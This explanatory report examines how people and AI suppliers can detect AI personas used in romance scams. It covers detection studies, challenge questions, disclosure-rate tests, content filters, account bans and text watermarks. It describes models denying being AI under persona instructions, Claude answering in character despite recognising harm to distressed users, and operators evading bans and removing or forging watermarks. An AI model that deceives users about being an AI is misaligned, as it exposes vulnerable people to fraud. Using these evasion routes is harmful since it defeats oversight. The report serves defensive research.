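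Participants judged 32% of the AI teammates to be AI, but also 28% of the human ones. If the odds were even beforehand, such a verdict therefore raises the probability that a teammate is an AI to only about 53%. The transcripts contained enough evidence to do better, since a classifier that used features of the conversation identified the AIs accurately. Participants relied on impressions of speed, fluency and scriptedness, which had little to do with whether a teammate was an AI. On average, they rated AI teammates slightly less human than human ones (5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale), but that difference is too small to help someone judge one stranger.

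A general suspicion of AI doesn't fix this. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that after online group discussions, 61% to 66% of participants believed an AI had taken part, including 61% in the groups that had no AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human, which is sensible in general but doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular stranger is human.

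These were group discussions, and private chats may differ. The comparison with the Turing test is also loose, because questioners there could compare an AI directly with a human. Being alert may help people spot an AI that plays no character, since questioners in the Turing test identified such AIs more often than not, but it did not help those questioners spot AIs that had been given personas.

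Showing the conversation to a friend may not help much either, at least if the friend judges only the writing. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit threads, one real and one written by a model. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, and longer threads were not reliably easier to judge. Those threads were public discussions among several users, so a friend reading private messages might notice other things, such as a request for money.

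### Seven days on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam insiders, also ran the experiment closest to a real romance-baiting chat. They told participants they would spend a week getting to know two people, for a study of how relationships form online. One of the two was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made its messages look like casual texting. Participants chatted with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, by text only. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

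Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They scored the AI higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be rare if they trusted both partners equally). They also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant called the AI "a very good listener". On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

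Some participants had doubts, usually because the AI seemed to know so much, but simple excuses reassured them. When one asked whether their partner was using AI to answer, the AI replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it blamed a bad memory.

Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since odd moments that participants had explained away now looked like evidence. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the week's messages must have contained real clues. Participants may have needed only a reason to look for them. The human partners may also have been easy to recognise, which would have made choosing between the two easier than judging the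 AI alone.

The experiment was small, and the participants came mainly from a university community. Gressel and colleagues think real targets might be easier to deceive, because these participants were probably more used to technology than most victims. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their job after six hours of training. A scammer with months of practice might have earned more trust, so the AI's lead could be smaller over real criminals than over these recruits.

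The request was also far less serious than asking someone to invest their savings. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some participants may have found more useful. Because the study required daily contact, it can't show how many people would have stopped replying to either partner in the first few days.

### Practice and age

Jones and Bergen never told their questioners whether they had guessed right, so the questioners had little chance to improve. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) gave middle-school pupils at a summer camp that chance through a game. Three pupils chatted anonymously with three AI doubles, each imitating one of the pupils. After every 100-second round the pupils voted on whom to eliminate, and at the end they saw who had been an AI. Before the second day's games, the pupils answered questions about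 their slang and favourite topics, and the software used their answers to make the doubles more convincing.

The share of votes that correctly named an AI rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second. If practice had no effect, a gain this large would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The evidence of improvement was stronger in an analysis that adjusted for the round and the number of players left. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without a time limit scored about 92% on both days, so the second day's games were probably not much easier.

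These scores are far higher than the adults' in the other studies, but the game was easier. Three of a pupil's five companions were AIs, so a random first vote would be right 60% of the time. Pupils could also recognise their own double, because it claimed to be them, and they could follow one another's votes. The doubles ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old.

The pupils' change of strategy may be more useful than their scores. Between the first day and the second, the share of their messages that were irrelevant or chaotic fell from 38% to 9%, while the share that used something the AI could not know rose from 3% to 15%. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. Another found that the AI would say six people were in the chat, when the pupils knew that only three were human.

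Strangers on a dating app may share a town or a workplace, though not a room. A question about something local that hardly anyone has written about online could work in a similar way, but an honest newcomer might fail it too. A model can also pass by giving a plausible answer if the person asking doesn't know the right one.

Evidence on older adults is limited. Neither Jones and Bergen nor Yan and colleagues found that age affected how well people identified AIs in text chats. But Jones and Bergen's Prolific groups had average ages of 39 and 41, with a standard deviation of about 12 years, so they must have included few people over 65.

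Age seems to matter more with pictures than with text. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a d′ score for how well people in five age groups distinguished real portraits from generated ones, where guessing scores zero. The score fell from 2.33 for people in their twenties to 0.87 for people in their sixties, which is roughly 88% and 67% correct answers if both kinds of portrait are equally common. Romance scams use both pictures and text, so an older person may be no worse than a younger one at judging the messages but easier to fool with the photos.

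### Questions that models get wrong

A person can also set the other party a small task that people find easy and models find hard. The best-known example is counting the letters in a word, which is hard for a language model because it receives the word as one or more tokens and does not see the letters directly. Another is reading ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. People see the overall shape, while a model receives a long row of tokens in which the vertical lines are hard to follow.

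In *Are You Human?*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) tested 210 such challenges on nine leading models of that year, which played a car salesman or a tax scammer. Explicit challenges were tasks with a checkable answer, such as counting letters or saying whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Implicit challenges were messages designed to make a model drop its character. Explicit challenges exposed the models 78.4% of the time, and implicit ones 22.9%.

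People solved 78% of the explicit challenges, while the best model averaged 56% in the comparison with people. The models playing a character did much worse, partly because they often ignored the task and kept talking about cars or taxes. A real person who receives a maths puzzle from a new match might ignore it too. The human score comes from participants who were paid to solve the puzzles, so it probably overstates how often a human match would pass.

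Even with that score, a wrong answer is only moderately strong evidence. About 78% of models and 22% of people fail, so a model is roughly 3.6 times as likely to fail as a person. If the recipient thought an AI and a person were equally likely, a failure should raise the probability of an AI to 78%. If only 0.5% of conversations involve an automated account, as in the earlier example, the probability would rise to less than 2%. Implicit challenges provide even weaker evidence. The software that judged the replies mistook 11% of real people for AIs, often because they gave replies like "good" or "sure", so a model is only about twice as likely to fail as a person.

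The researchers also found that many of their human participants were using AI. They removed 20 of the 41 people in the implicit study for this reason, after some had replied fluently in Hmong and Zulu. In the explicit study, they rejected 37 of 93 for using AI or finishing suspiciously fast. A challenge shows only who or what produced that one answer. An honest person who pastes the puzzle into a chatbot may look like an AI, and a worker on a hybrid account can solve the puzzle personally and let the model write the next message.

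Letter counting is unlikely to be a dependable test in late 2026. The 2024 questions worked partly because models had to give a short answer at once, and many newer models work through a problem before replying. A model that can run a small program can count letters exactly. Gressel and his co-authors expected access to such tools to soon make their challenges obsolete.

ASCII art has remained a useful test for longer. *Bot or Human?* (2023) proposed it when GPT-4 was new. Chong's *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could read strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn this way. No model read a whole string correctly when it was given as text, and the best model succeeded only 0.16% of the time when it was given as an image. Chong also played the models questions with other voices talking over them. Gemini's accuracy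 fell from 75% to 48%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so overlapping speech is a weaker test.

Chong did not measure how well people do on either task, so the number of honest people who would fail is unknown. Chong also expects that training on ASCII art would eventually close the gap, and AI companies have released stronger models since the tests. The pictures are awkward to use in private messages because most chat apps use letters of different widths and wrap long lines, which scrambles the drawing unless the sender turns it into an image. Passing such a test gives only brief reassurance, because the model behind an account can change from one day to the next.

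### Asking for a photo or a video call

People often advise daters to ask for a live photo or a video call. Either request can expose an account that can only send text, and the April network's personas had instructions to deflect both. But honest people also refuse, because they are shy, at work, or unwilling to send pictures to a stranger.

A photo is the weaker of the two checks. Asking for a particular pose rules out a stolen picture more reliably than asking for any selfie, but an image model can produce a pose on request. Software could help judge the photo, since the 2026 portrait study found that the strongest AI models now detect generated faces better than people in their twenties do. But the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely than people's did, so a model's confident verdict on one photo could mislead.

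For now, fully generated video seems easier to recognise. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes live video conversations between people and AI agents. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they never had. The most common clues included unnatural movement and facial expressions. But participants were answering a question that presupposed the agent was an AI, and people in the WhatsApp experiment also found the AI obvious once they knew about it. All the partners were AI agents, so the figures don't show how often people would mistake a human with a bad connection for an AI.

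The results for voice calls are less clear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine but misclassified about 30% of dialogues between two humans.

The bigger problem with video calls is that an operator can put a real person on camera. The April network's gig workers took live calls, and scam compounds use stand-ins or face-swapping software. In a face swap, a real person moves and speaks behind the false face, so the unnatural movements that exposed the AI agents are probably less noticeable.

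A completed call is therefore good evidence against a lone chatbot but poor evidence against an organised business whose staff can take the call. As an illustration with assumed percentages, suppose 70% of honest matches agree to a call within a week, while operators without staff manage one 5% of the time and operators with stand-ins manage one 50% of the time. A completed call then lowers the odds that a match is an operator without staff, rather than an honest person, by a factor of 14. For an operator with stand-ins, it lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.4.

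Calls do take the operator some effort, since a worker who resembles the photos has to be available. Several calls at unplanned times are harder to staff than one the persona has scheduled. The caller can also bring up something from last week's messages, which a stand-in may not have read, though plenty of real people forget what they wrote a week ago.

A video call shows only who is on camera at that moment. A model may write every message before and after the call, and the person on the screen may be the scammer.

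## What the supplier of the language model can see and stop

When an operator's persona chats on an encrypted messenger, the operator's software sends each incoming message to the model supplier in readable form, along with the persona's instructions and usually the earlier conversation. The supplier's model then writes the reply. The supplier therefore receives text that WhatsApp cannot read, from every conversation the operator runs through its supplier account. It usually does not know who the recipients are. The text may include their first names and details of their lives, but normally not their phone numbers or dating profiles, so the supplier can seldom warn them.

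A supplier can train its models to admit to being AI, scan messages for signs of harm, and investigate and ban customers. Of these three, researchers have measured the training most thoroughly.

### Admitting to being an AI when asked

An app can tell its users that they are talking to an AI, but a dishonest operator will leave that notice out. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes building disclosure into the model, so that it identifies itself as an AI whenever a user directly asks. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

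One study tested whether existing models already disclose that they are AI when asked. It used 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and 35 sets of instructions for the model. Five sets described a helpful assistant, and the other 30 gave the model one of five invented identities, with either a short or a long description. Some of these 30 also told the model to stay in character or to hide that it was an AI. Each combination was repeated ten times, which made 7,000 test cases for each text model. Two models could also take spoken questions, and six synthetic voices asked each question, which made 42,000 spoken test cases per model.

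Another model sorted the replies into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human. It agreed with human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 200 replies. The table shows the results for the six text models.

| Instructions to the model | Replies that clearly disclosed |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models, much lower for Hume's EVI |
| Invented person | Under 50% for most models |
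| Invented person, with an order to stay in character | Lower still |
| Invented person, with an order to hide being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row shows that an operator can suppress most disclosures without asking the model to withhold them. Giving the model a name and an age was enough, and longer descriptions generally lowered the disclosure rate further.

Gressel and colleagues got a similar result with the persona from their WhatsApp experiment, which was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. They put five questions that an ordinary person might ask, including one that accused the chat partner of unethical deception, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, asking each question 20 times per model. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the persona was an AI. With 100 tries per model, the true disclosure rate for those questions could still be as high as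 about 3%, but that would be little help to a victim.

### Newer models and the questions people ask

The institute's follow-up, *RealityTest* (2026), replaced the researchers' questions with ones written by ordinary people. In the study, 784 people from 49 countries saw the last message of an invented conversation and said what they would reply to find out whether the other party was an AI. They gave 3,152 answers in five languages.

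In only 31% of the answers did participants ask directly whether the other party was an AI. In another 18% they asked about the other party's life, for example whether they were married, and in 11% they asked the other party to do something, such as join a video call. In about 3% they tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems. In the remaining 37% they did not probe. Some had misunderstood the task, and others carried on chatting, left, or checked the organisation instead.

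Direct questions were even rarer in dating and scam scenarios. People in the dating scenarios more often asked for something like a video call, probably because asking whether someone is a bot could offend a real match. All these participants had instructions to find out whether they were talking to a bot, so daters who suspect nothing will presumably ask even less often.

The researchers then asked 17 text models only the direct questions. The models had instructions to play a role but none about disclosure. Rates ranged from 8% to 92%.

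| Model | Direct questions that led to disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

Google's models had some of the lowest disclosure rates. The wording of the question explained more of the variation in results (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), and even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time for some wordings. Rephrasing the question after an evasive reply may therefore help.

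GPT-5.1 scored considerably higher on disclosure than GPT-4o, which suggests that suppliers can improve it, since both models came from the same company. The improvement mostly disappeared when the instructions told the model to hide what it was. Under those instructions, disclosure by the best three text models and the best three speech models fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90%, with no role to play, to below 5%. AI companies have released newer models since, but the studio behind the April 2026 dating network was also able to make a model hide what it was. According to Anthropic, Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges its investigators sampled.

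Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, but the four models that *RealityTest* compared in both forms did so slightly less often in speech. *RealityTest* asked different questions in speech and in text, so neither result settles whether it is better to ask by phone.

If a recipient asks whether an account is an AI, a "yes" is strong evidence that it is, but a denial hardly lowers the probability. Suppose an AI persona discloses that it is an AI 5% of the time when asked, and honest people never claim to be AI. If the recipient thought an AI and a person equally likely, a denial would lower the probability of an AI from 50% to about 49%.

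### Building disclosure into the model

Adding a sentence to the model's instructions can help it disclose that it is an AI, if the operator has not forbidden disclosure. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, how they had acquired their knowledge, without asking whether they were AI. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When the instructions gave them a human profession, they did so in 36.2% of replies on average, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon.

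In a second experiment on the neurosurgeon persona, Diep added a sentence asking the model to answer honestly about its true nature, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently keep the role and still say they were AI.

Gausen and colleagues tried something similar against a hostile operator. They put an instruction always to disclose in front of the operator's own instructions. When the operator's instructions ordered the model to hide that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero. An instruction that competes with the operator's is therefore a weak defence, and the team proposes several ways to make disclosure harder to override:

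- **Rewards during training.** The supplier can reward honest answers to questions about identity, though the model may learn stock phrases that it then uses in the wrong places.
- **Written principles.** The supplier can write disclosure into the principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training.
- **Training against suppression.** The model practises on instructions that try to prevent disclosure, and learns to treat a persona's style as adjustable but honesty about being an AI as fixed.
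- **A separate filter.** Software looks for questions about identity and blocks or replaces evasive replies. The supplier can update it quickly, but attackers can look for ways around it.

Suppliers already use these methods to prevent other kinds of harm. The team did not test how well they would work for disclosure.

The main objection concerns consensual role-play. People pay for AI companions and interactive stories knowing what they are, and a character that keeps announcing it is software spoils the experience. Gausen and colleagues therefore require disclosure only on request, and they separate what the system is from the part it plays. A companion asked "Are you my girlfriend?" may say yes, and it may describe an invented childhood. If the user asks "Are you human?", it has to step out of the role, but it can offer to resume afterwards.

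This rule would occasionally interrupt a scene in which one character asks another whether it is human. That seems acceptable, because under the same rule a deceived dater would learn that they are talking to a machine. The rule would apply to both kinds of app because the supplier often cannot distinguish a companion app from a deceptive one. In the April network, for example, no single exchange showed the deception.

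Indirect questions are harder to handle. The proposed rule would not require disclosure when a cautious dater asks for a video call or asks whether the other person is married. Extending it to such questions would make companion apps nearly unusable, because their users ask them all the time. The rule mainly protects people who are suspicious enough to ask outright whether they are talking to an AI and willing to risk offending a real match. Gausen and colleagues accept that it cannot help those who never think to ask, and suggest public campaigns to encourage the question. They considered a fixed phrase that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because people would have to know the phrase and attackers would know what to train the model to ignore.

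Even a disclosure rule that worked perfectly would cover only some personas. Suppose 60% of AI personas ran on models that always admitted to being AI when asked, and the rest never did. If an account had a 50% chance of being an AI, a denial would lower that to about 29%, which is useful but far from conclusive. Someone who had learned that "AIs have to admit it" might also wrongly trust a denial from the other 40%, or from a hybrid account on which a worker typed the answer.

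### Why content filters pass friendly messages

Suppliers also offer filters that check text for harmful content. A typical filter scores each message against categories such as harassment, violence or sexual content, and flags it if any score passes a threshold. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send real victims' conversations to outside companies. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues based on tactics from a scammer's playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages, with 30 to 50 messages a day. GPT-4.1 checked that the expected tactics were present, three human experts reviewed 40% of the dialogues, and the researchers kept only those rated valid. They also generated tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats, 250 of each.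 A conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages triggered the filter.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues read the flagged romance-baiting conversations behind the 18.8% figure and found that every flag was spurious. OpenAI's filter, for instance, had classified an affectionate tease about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore reported that the filters correctly identified 0% of the romance-baiting dialogues.

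The paper lists these errors under "FPR", which usually stands for false positive rate, but the column gives the share of flags that were wrong. In the e-commerce row, Llama Guard 3 flagged 189 of the 250 scams, and the paper's 2.65% matches five wrong flags out of those 189. For ordinary chats, the paper gives Llama Guard 3 an "FPR" of 100% because its only flag was a mistake, but its false positive rate in the usual sense was one in 250, or 0.4%.

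Some of the false flags probably occurred because the dialogues were long. A filter that wrongly flagged only one message in about 1,350 would flag 18.8% of 280-message conversations. The ordinary chats may have been shorter, and flirtatious teasing may also resemble harassment more than everyday talk does.

The filters miss friendly talk because they have no category for it. Tax scammers make threats and demands, which Llama Guard 3 catches because it covers non-violent crimes. The other two filters screen mainly for toxic or otherwise harmful speech, which a polite fraudster avoids. A romance-baiting persona asks about lunch, remembers a sister's name and offers sympathy, and a filter that flagged this would also flag ordinary messages between most couples. A senior specialist handles the demand for money in the Sinker stage, and those messages may never pass through the same model.

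The test used machine-written dialogues, which may be tidier than real ones. Its three filters are tools that developers choose to run on their own apps, and a fraudulent operator has no reason to install them. The results therefore show how little a check of individual messages can find, but they do not measure any private monitoring a supplier runs across its customers.

Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This would work best on operators who use one model throughout. It would have been less effective against the April network, which charged for the chat itself, so the conversation never had to turn to money.

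A supplier may find better clues in recipients' messages. People who repeatedly propose a real meeting, or complain that an app promised them humans, probably do not know they are talking to a model. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before replying, including in cases where a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but still answered in character. A supplier that monitored this reasoning could treat such passages as a reason to investigate the customer.

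### Investigating and banning customers

Operators often reveal themselves through the other work they ask a model to do. In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, while staff ran the business through ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports that assigned each victim a "kill" value, the amount the staff hoped to take in the final demand. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

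The receptionist's messages alone might have looked like role-play, but the reports showed what the conversations were for. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026 left similar evidence. Its users forged passports and legal notices, and created adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, so some of the accounts it closed may have belonged to victims of forced labour.

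Such records are good evidence of fraud but poor evidence of its scale. In both cases OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. The July network may have contacted hundreds of people, and the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses, and scammers reporting to their managers have reasons to exaggerate.

The supplier that runs a chatbot can find much less when the operator keeps its internal documents elsewhere. But the April studio used Claude to build its apps as well as to run the personas, and Anthropic learned from developer documents how the apps behaved differently during store review.

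A ban stops the supplier's model from writing further messages, but it does not end the operation or inform the recipients. Unless another company intervenes, the operator can resume the conversations a day later with a different model. Recipients may notice a change in style, or they may accept an excuse for the silence, such as a busy week.

### Resellers, rival suppliers and open-weight models

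Many operators buy access from resellers instead of under their own names. The resellers open large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen cards. The April studio used resellers and proxy services based in China to obtain and rotate its access to Claude, including many throwaway accounts. Anthropic could link some accounts directly to the studio's employees.

A reseller's account can mix the traffic of many customers. Anthropic describes one, in a case unrelated to dating, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator looking at such an account sees fragments of several businesses and may struggle to tell which messages belong together. But reselling also leaves traces, and Anthropic says its general checks for abusive accounts often catch accounts from reseller networks, so a supplier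 can remove a persona operator without recognising the personas.

Banned users can replace lost accounts quickly. Anthropic's clearest account of what happened after a ban concerns a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users could also still reach Claude through services with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the supplier does not keep the text, so investigators cannot search those conversations later. A persona business might recover more slowly, but its costs are probably similar.

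Offenders can also get around one supplier's refusal by taking the request to a competitor's model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding offenders who used several AI models. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The life-science platform automated this step by sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

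A company that sells access to a language model may pass requests to another company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. An operator who rented Kimi during that period could have been running a persona on Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic would have seen the conversations despite having no direct relationship with the operator.

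Suppliers reduce these gaps by sharing findings, as Anthropic did with the companies whose models had handled the April network's pictures and suggested replies. Sharing works when each company can recognise the same operator in its own records, which is harder when the operator gets access through a reseller.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no supplier receives the conversations. Anthropic faced this limit in another field when it banned a customer who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so the ban stopped the design work but left the finished system running. For persona chat, a local model does not have to match the best commercial ones. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, questioners picked the openly available Llama 3.1, playing a persona, as the human about as often as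 they picked the real person. An operator can also retrain a local model, so it might stop disclosing that it is an AI even if its developer trained it to do so.

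## Watermarks, signed content and proof that an account belongs to a person

A supplier that bans an operator cannot recall the messages its model has already written, and nothing obvious in them shows where they came from. The largest suppliers have therefore begun adding a *watermark* to their models' text, a hidden statistical pattern that software can recognise. Some dating apps instead certify their human users. They seek *proof of personhood*, which is evidence that one real human is behind an account, with or without revealing who.

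### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally the model uses a random number to choose, but a watermark makes many such choices follow a secret pattern.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one of the simplest designs:

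1. Before the model picks a word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, called γ.
2. The software raises the score of every green word by the same small amount, so the model picks green words more often than it otherwise would.
3. A detector that has the key rebuilds the lists for each position in a suspect text and counts the green words. It does not need the model.
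4. The detector compares the count with chance. People don't know the lists, so about a share γ of their words will be green.

If g of the T words in a text are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the size of a typical random fluctuation. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the marked model picks a green word 75% of the time. A 15-word message then has about 11.25 green words on average, compared with 7.5 by chance, so z is about 1.9. Roughly one human message in 40 would score that high by chance. A 200-word text has about 150 green words, compared with 100 by chance, so z is about 7.1, which almost never happens by chance. The 2023 paper flags texts with z above 4, which wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. At 75% green, a text needs about 64 words to reach that threshold.

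A bigger boost for green words makes the watermark easier to detect but can harm the writing. *WaterJudge* (2024) examines this trade-off. Predictable text is harder to mark whatever the size of the boost, because the model has few plausible words to choose from. Much early romantic chat is predictable, such as "Good morning, did you sleep well?"

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, and doesn't favour any list of words. The key and the few preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise have settled each word choice. The model still chooses "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match those the key would have produced. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference.

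Published detection rates for these gentler marks are lower than in the worked example. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its own method, textGrain. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. If the signal grows with the square root of length, as in the formula, the same detector would catch only about 9% of 20-token messages, which are usually about 15 words long.

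### Pooling messages, and what removes the mark

The surplus of green words adds up across messages, so messages that are weak evidence alone can be conclusive together. In the worked example, five 15-word messages from one account together reach an average z of 4.3. The detector should count a repeated phrase only once, because the same words always get the same colours. An identical greeting sent to 40 people is therefore one piece of evidence, and counting every copy could make a person's favourite greeting look watermarked by accident.

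Human writing in an account's messages dilutes the watermark signal. If a worker types half of a hybrid account's words, the green share falls from 75% to 62.5%, and the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same z. Paraphrasing has a similar effect. Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* describes follow-up research in which the inventors of the green-list method found that their watermark could survive rewording by people or machines, but that detection then sometimes needed considerably more text.

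In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. The drop is steep partly because each word's mark depends on its neighbours. If a scheme uses the four preceding words, a mark survives only when all five words are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the words, about 24% of marks survive (0.75⁵), and the detector needs about 18 times as much text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that OpenAI's design becomes undetectable sooner than two rival designs when people edit the text and its wording is predictable.

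Translating a watermarked message with software that adds no mark replaces every word, so a detector has no marked words left to count. Some researchers have moved the mark from words to meaning. In schemes like those studied in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), the detector checks whether whole sentences fall into secretly chosen regions of meaning. Rewording a sentence tends to keep it in the same region. A chat message may contain only one short sentence, so a detector would collect this evidence slowly.

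An operator can avoid watermarking altogether by using a model that never adds a watermark, and the open-weight models described earlier make this easy. *Look It Up* (2026), which develops a watermark for short texts, leaves heavy paraphrasing out of its tests because an attacker who can do it could often generate unmarked text directly.

Watermarks can also be forged, which could make an honest person's letter look machine-written. *Provenance, Not Proof*, published by the United Nations University, describes research at ETH Zurich in which an attacker spent under $50 on queries to a watermarked model and could then remove its watermark or imitate it on human text, with over 80% success. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found a general trade-off in which watermarks that survive editing can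 be forged and those that can't be forged are easy to remove.

### Which suppliers mark text in 2026

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) found text watermarking at Google but not at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI had a watermarking method but worried, among other things, that it would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. New European marking rules have since changed what the companies do.

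| Supplier | Text that carries a mark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website, Gemini API | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models everywhere, including through the API and cloud partners | Selected organisations, such as regulators, police, media and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026; API text only if the customer switches marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

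In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a Google representative answered no and later posted a correction. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support marking and warns that some older ones may not always mark content reliably. The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates by mid-August. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

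Very few of the fake-persona messages described so far would have carried a detectable watermark. The April 2026 dating network ran on Claude four months before Anthropic announced its watermark. Scam workers in Cambodia who polish their messages in ChatGPT are outside the region where OpenAI marks text by default, and an operator who buys access to OpenAI's API has no reason to opt in to watermarking. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's code of practice also exempts text under 200 tokens, which includes almost every chat message, though Anthropic marks all text from its supported models.

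Claude's mark would still help against operators who buy through resellers, because it stays in the text no matter who sold the access. But it doesn't identify the customer, so Anthropic would have to find the operator in its own records. Puccetti's study also covers logging, in which a supplier stores its models' output and compares suspect text with it. Logging suits chat better than watermarking, because one distinctive 15-word sentence from a victim's phone could be enough to find the account that generated it. However, logging doesn't work if the supplier has agreed not to keep the text.

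None of the three companies lets an ordinary recipient check a message. Each company's key detects only its own watermark, so a checking service would have to ask every supplier. Puccetti suggests a central service run by a trusted authority, but recipients would have to send it the private messages they wanted checked. Putting the keys on every phone would avoid that, but anyone who extracted them could forge watermarks. Gausen and colleagues conclude that tools of this kind need coordinated infrastructure and cannot give reliable answers during a conversation.

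If a platform did gain access, watermarks would wrongly flag far fewer people who write their own messages than style-based detectors do. With a threshold of z above 4, the example platform would flag only about 3,000 of its 99.5 million human conversations by chance. It would also flag daters who had used a watermarked model to translate or largely rewrite their messages. If 1% of the human conversations contained enough such text, that would add 995,000 flags, as many as the weak detector in the original example produced. In all of these added cases, the platform would correctly detect a model's text but wrongly flag a person's account.

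### Signed photos and videos

Chat messages are plain text with nowhere to attach a signature, but photos and videos are files that can carry one. Camera makers and software companies use an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera or program adds a note, called Content Credentials, about how the file was made, and signs the note together with a digital fingerprint of the content. Anyone can then check whether the note or the content has changed since signing.

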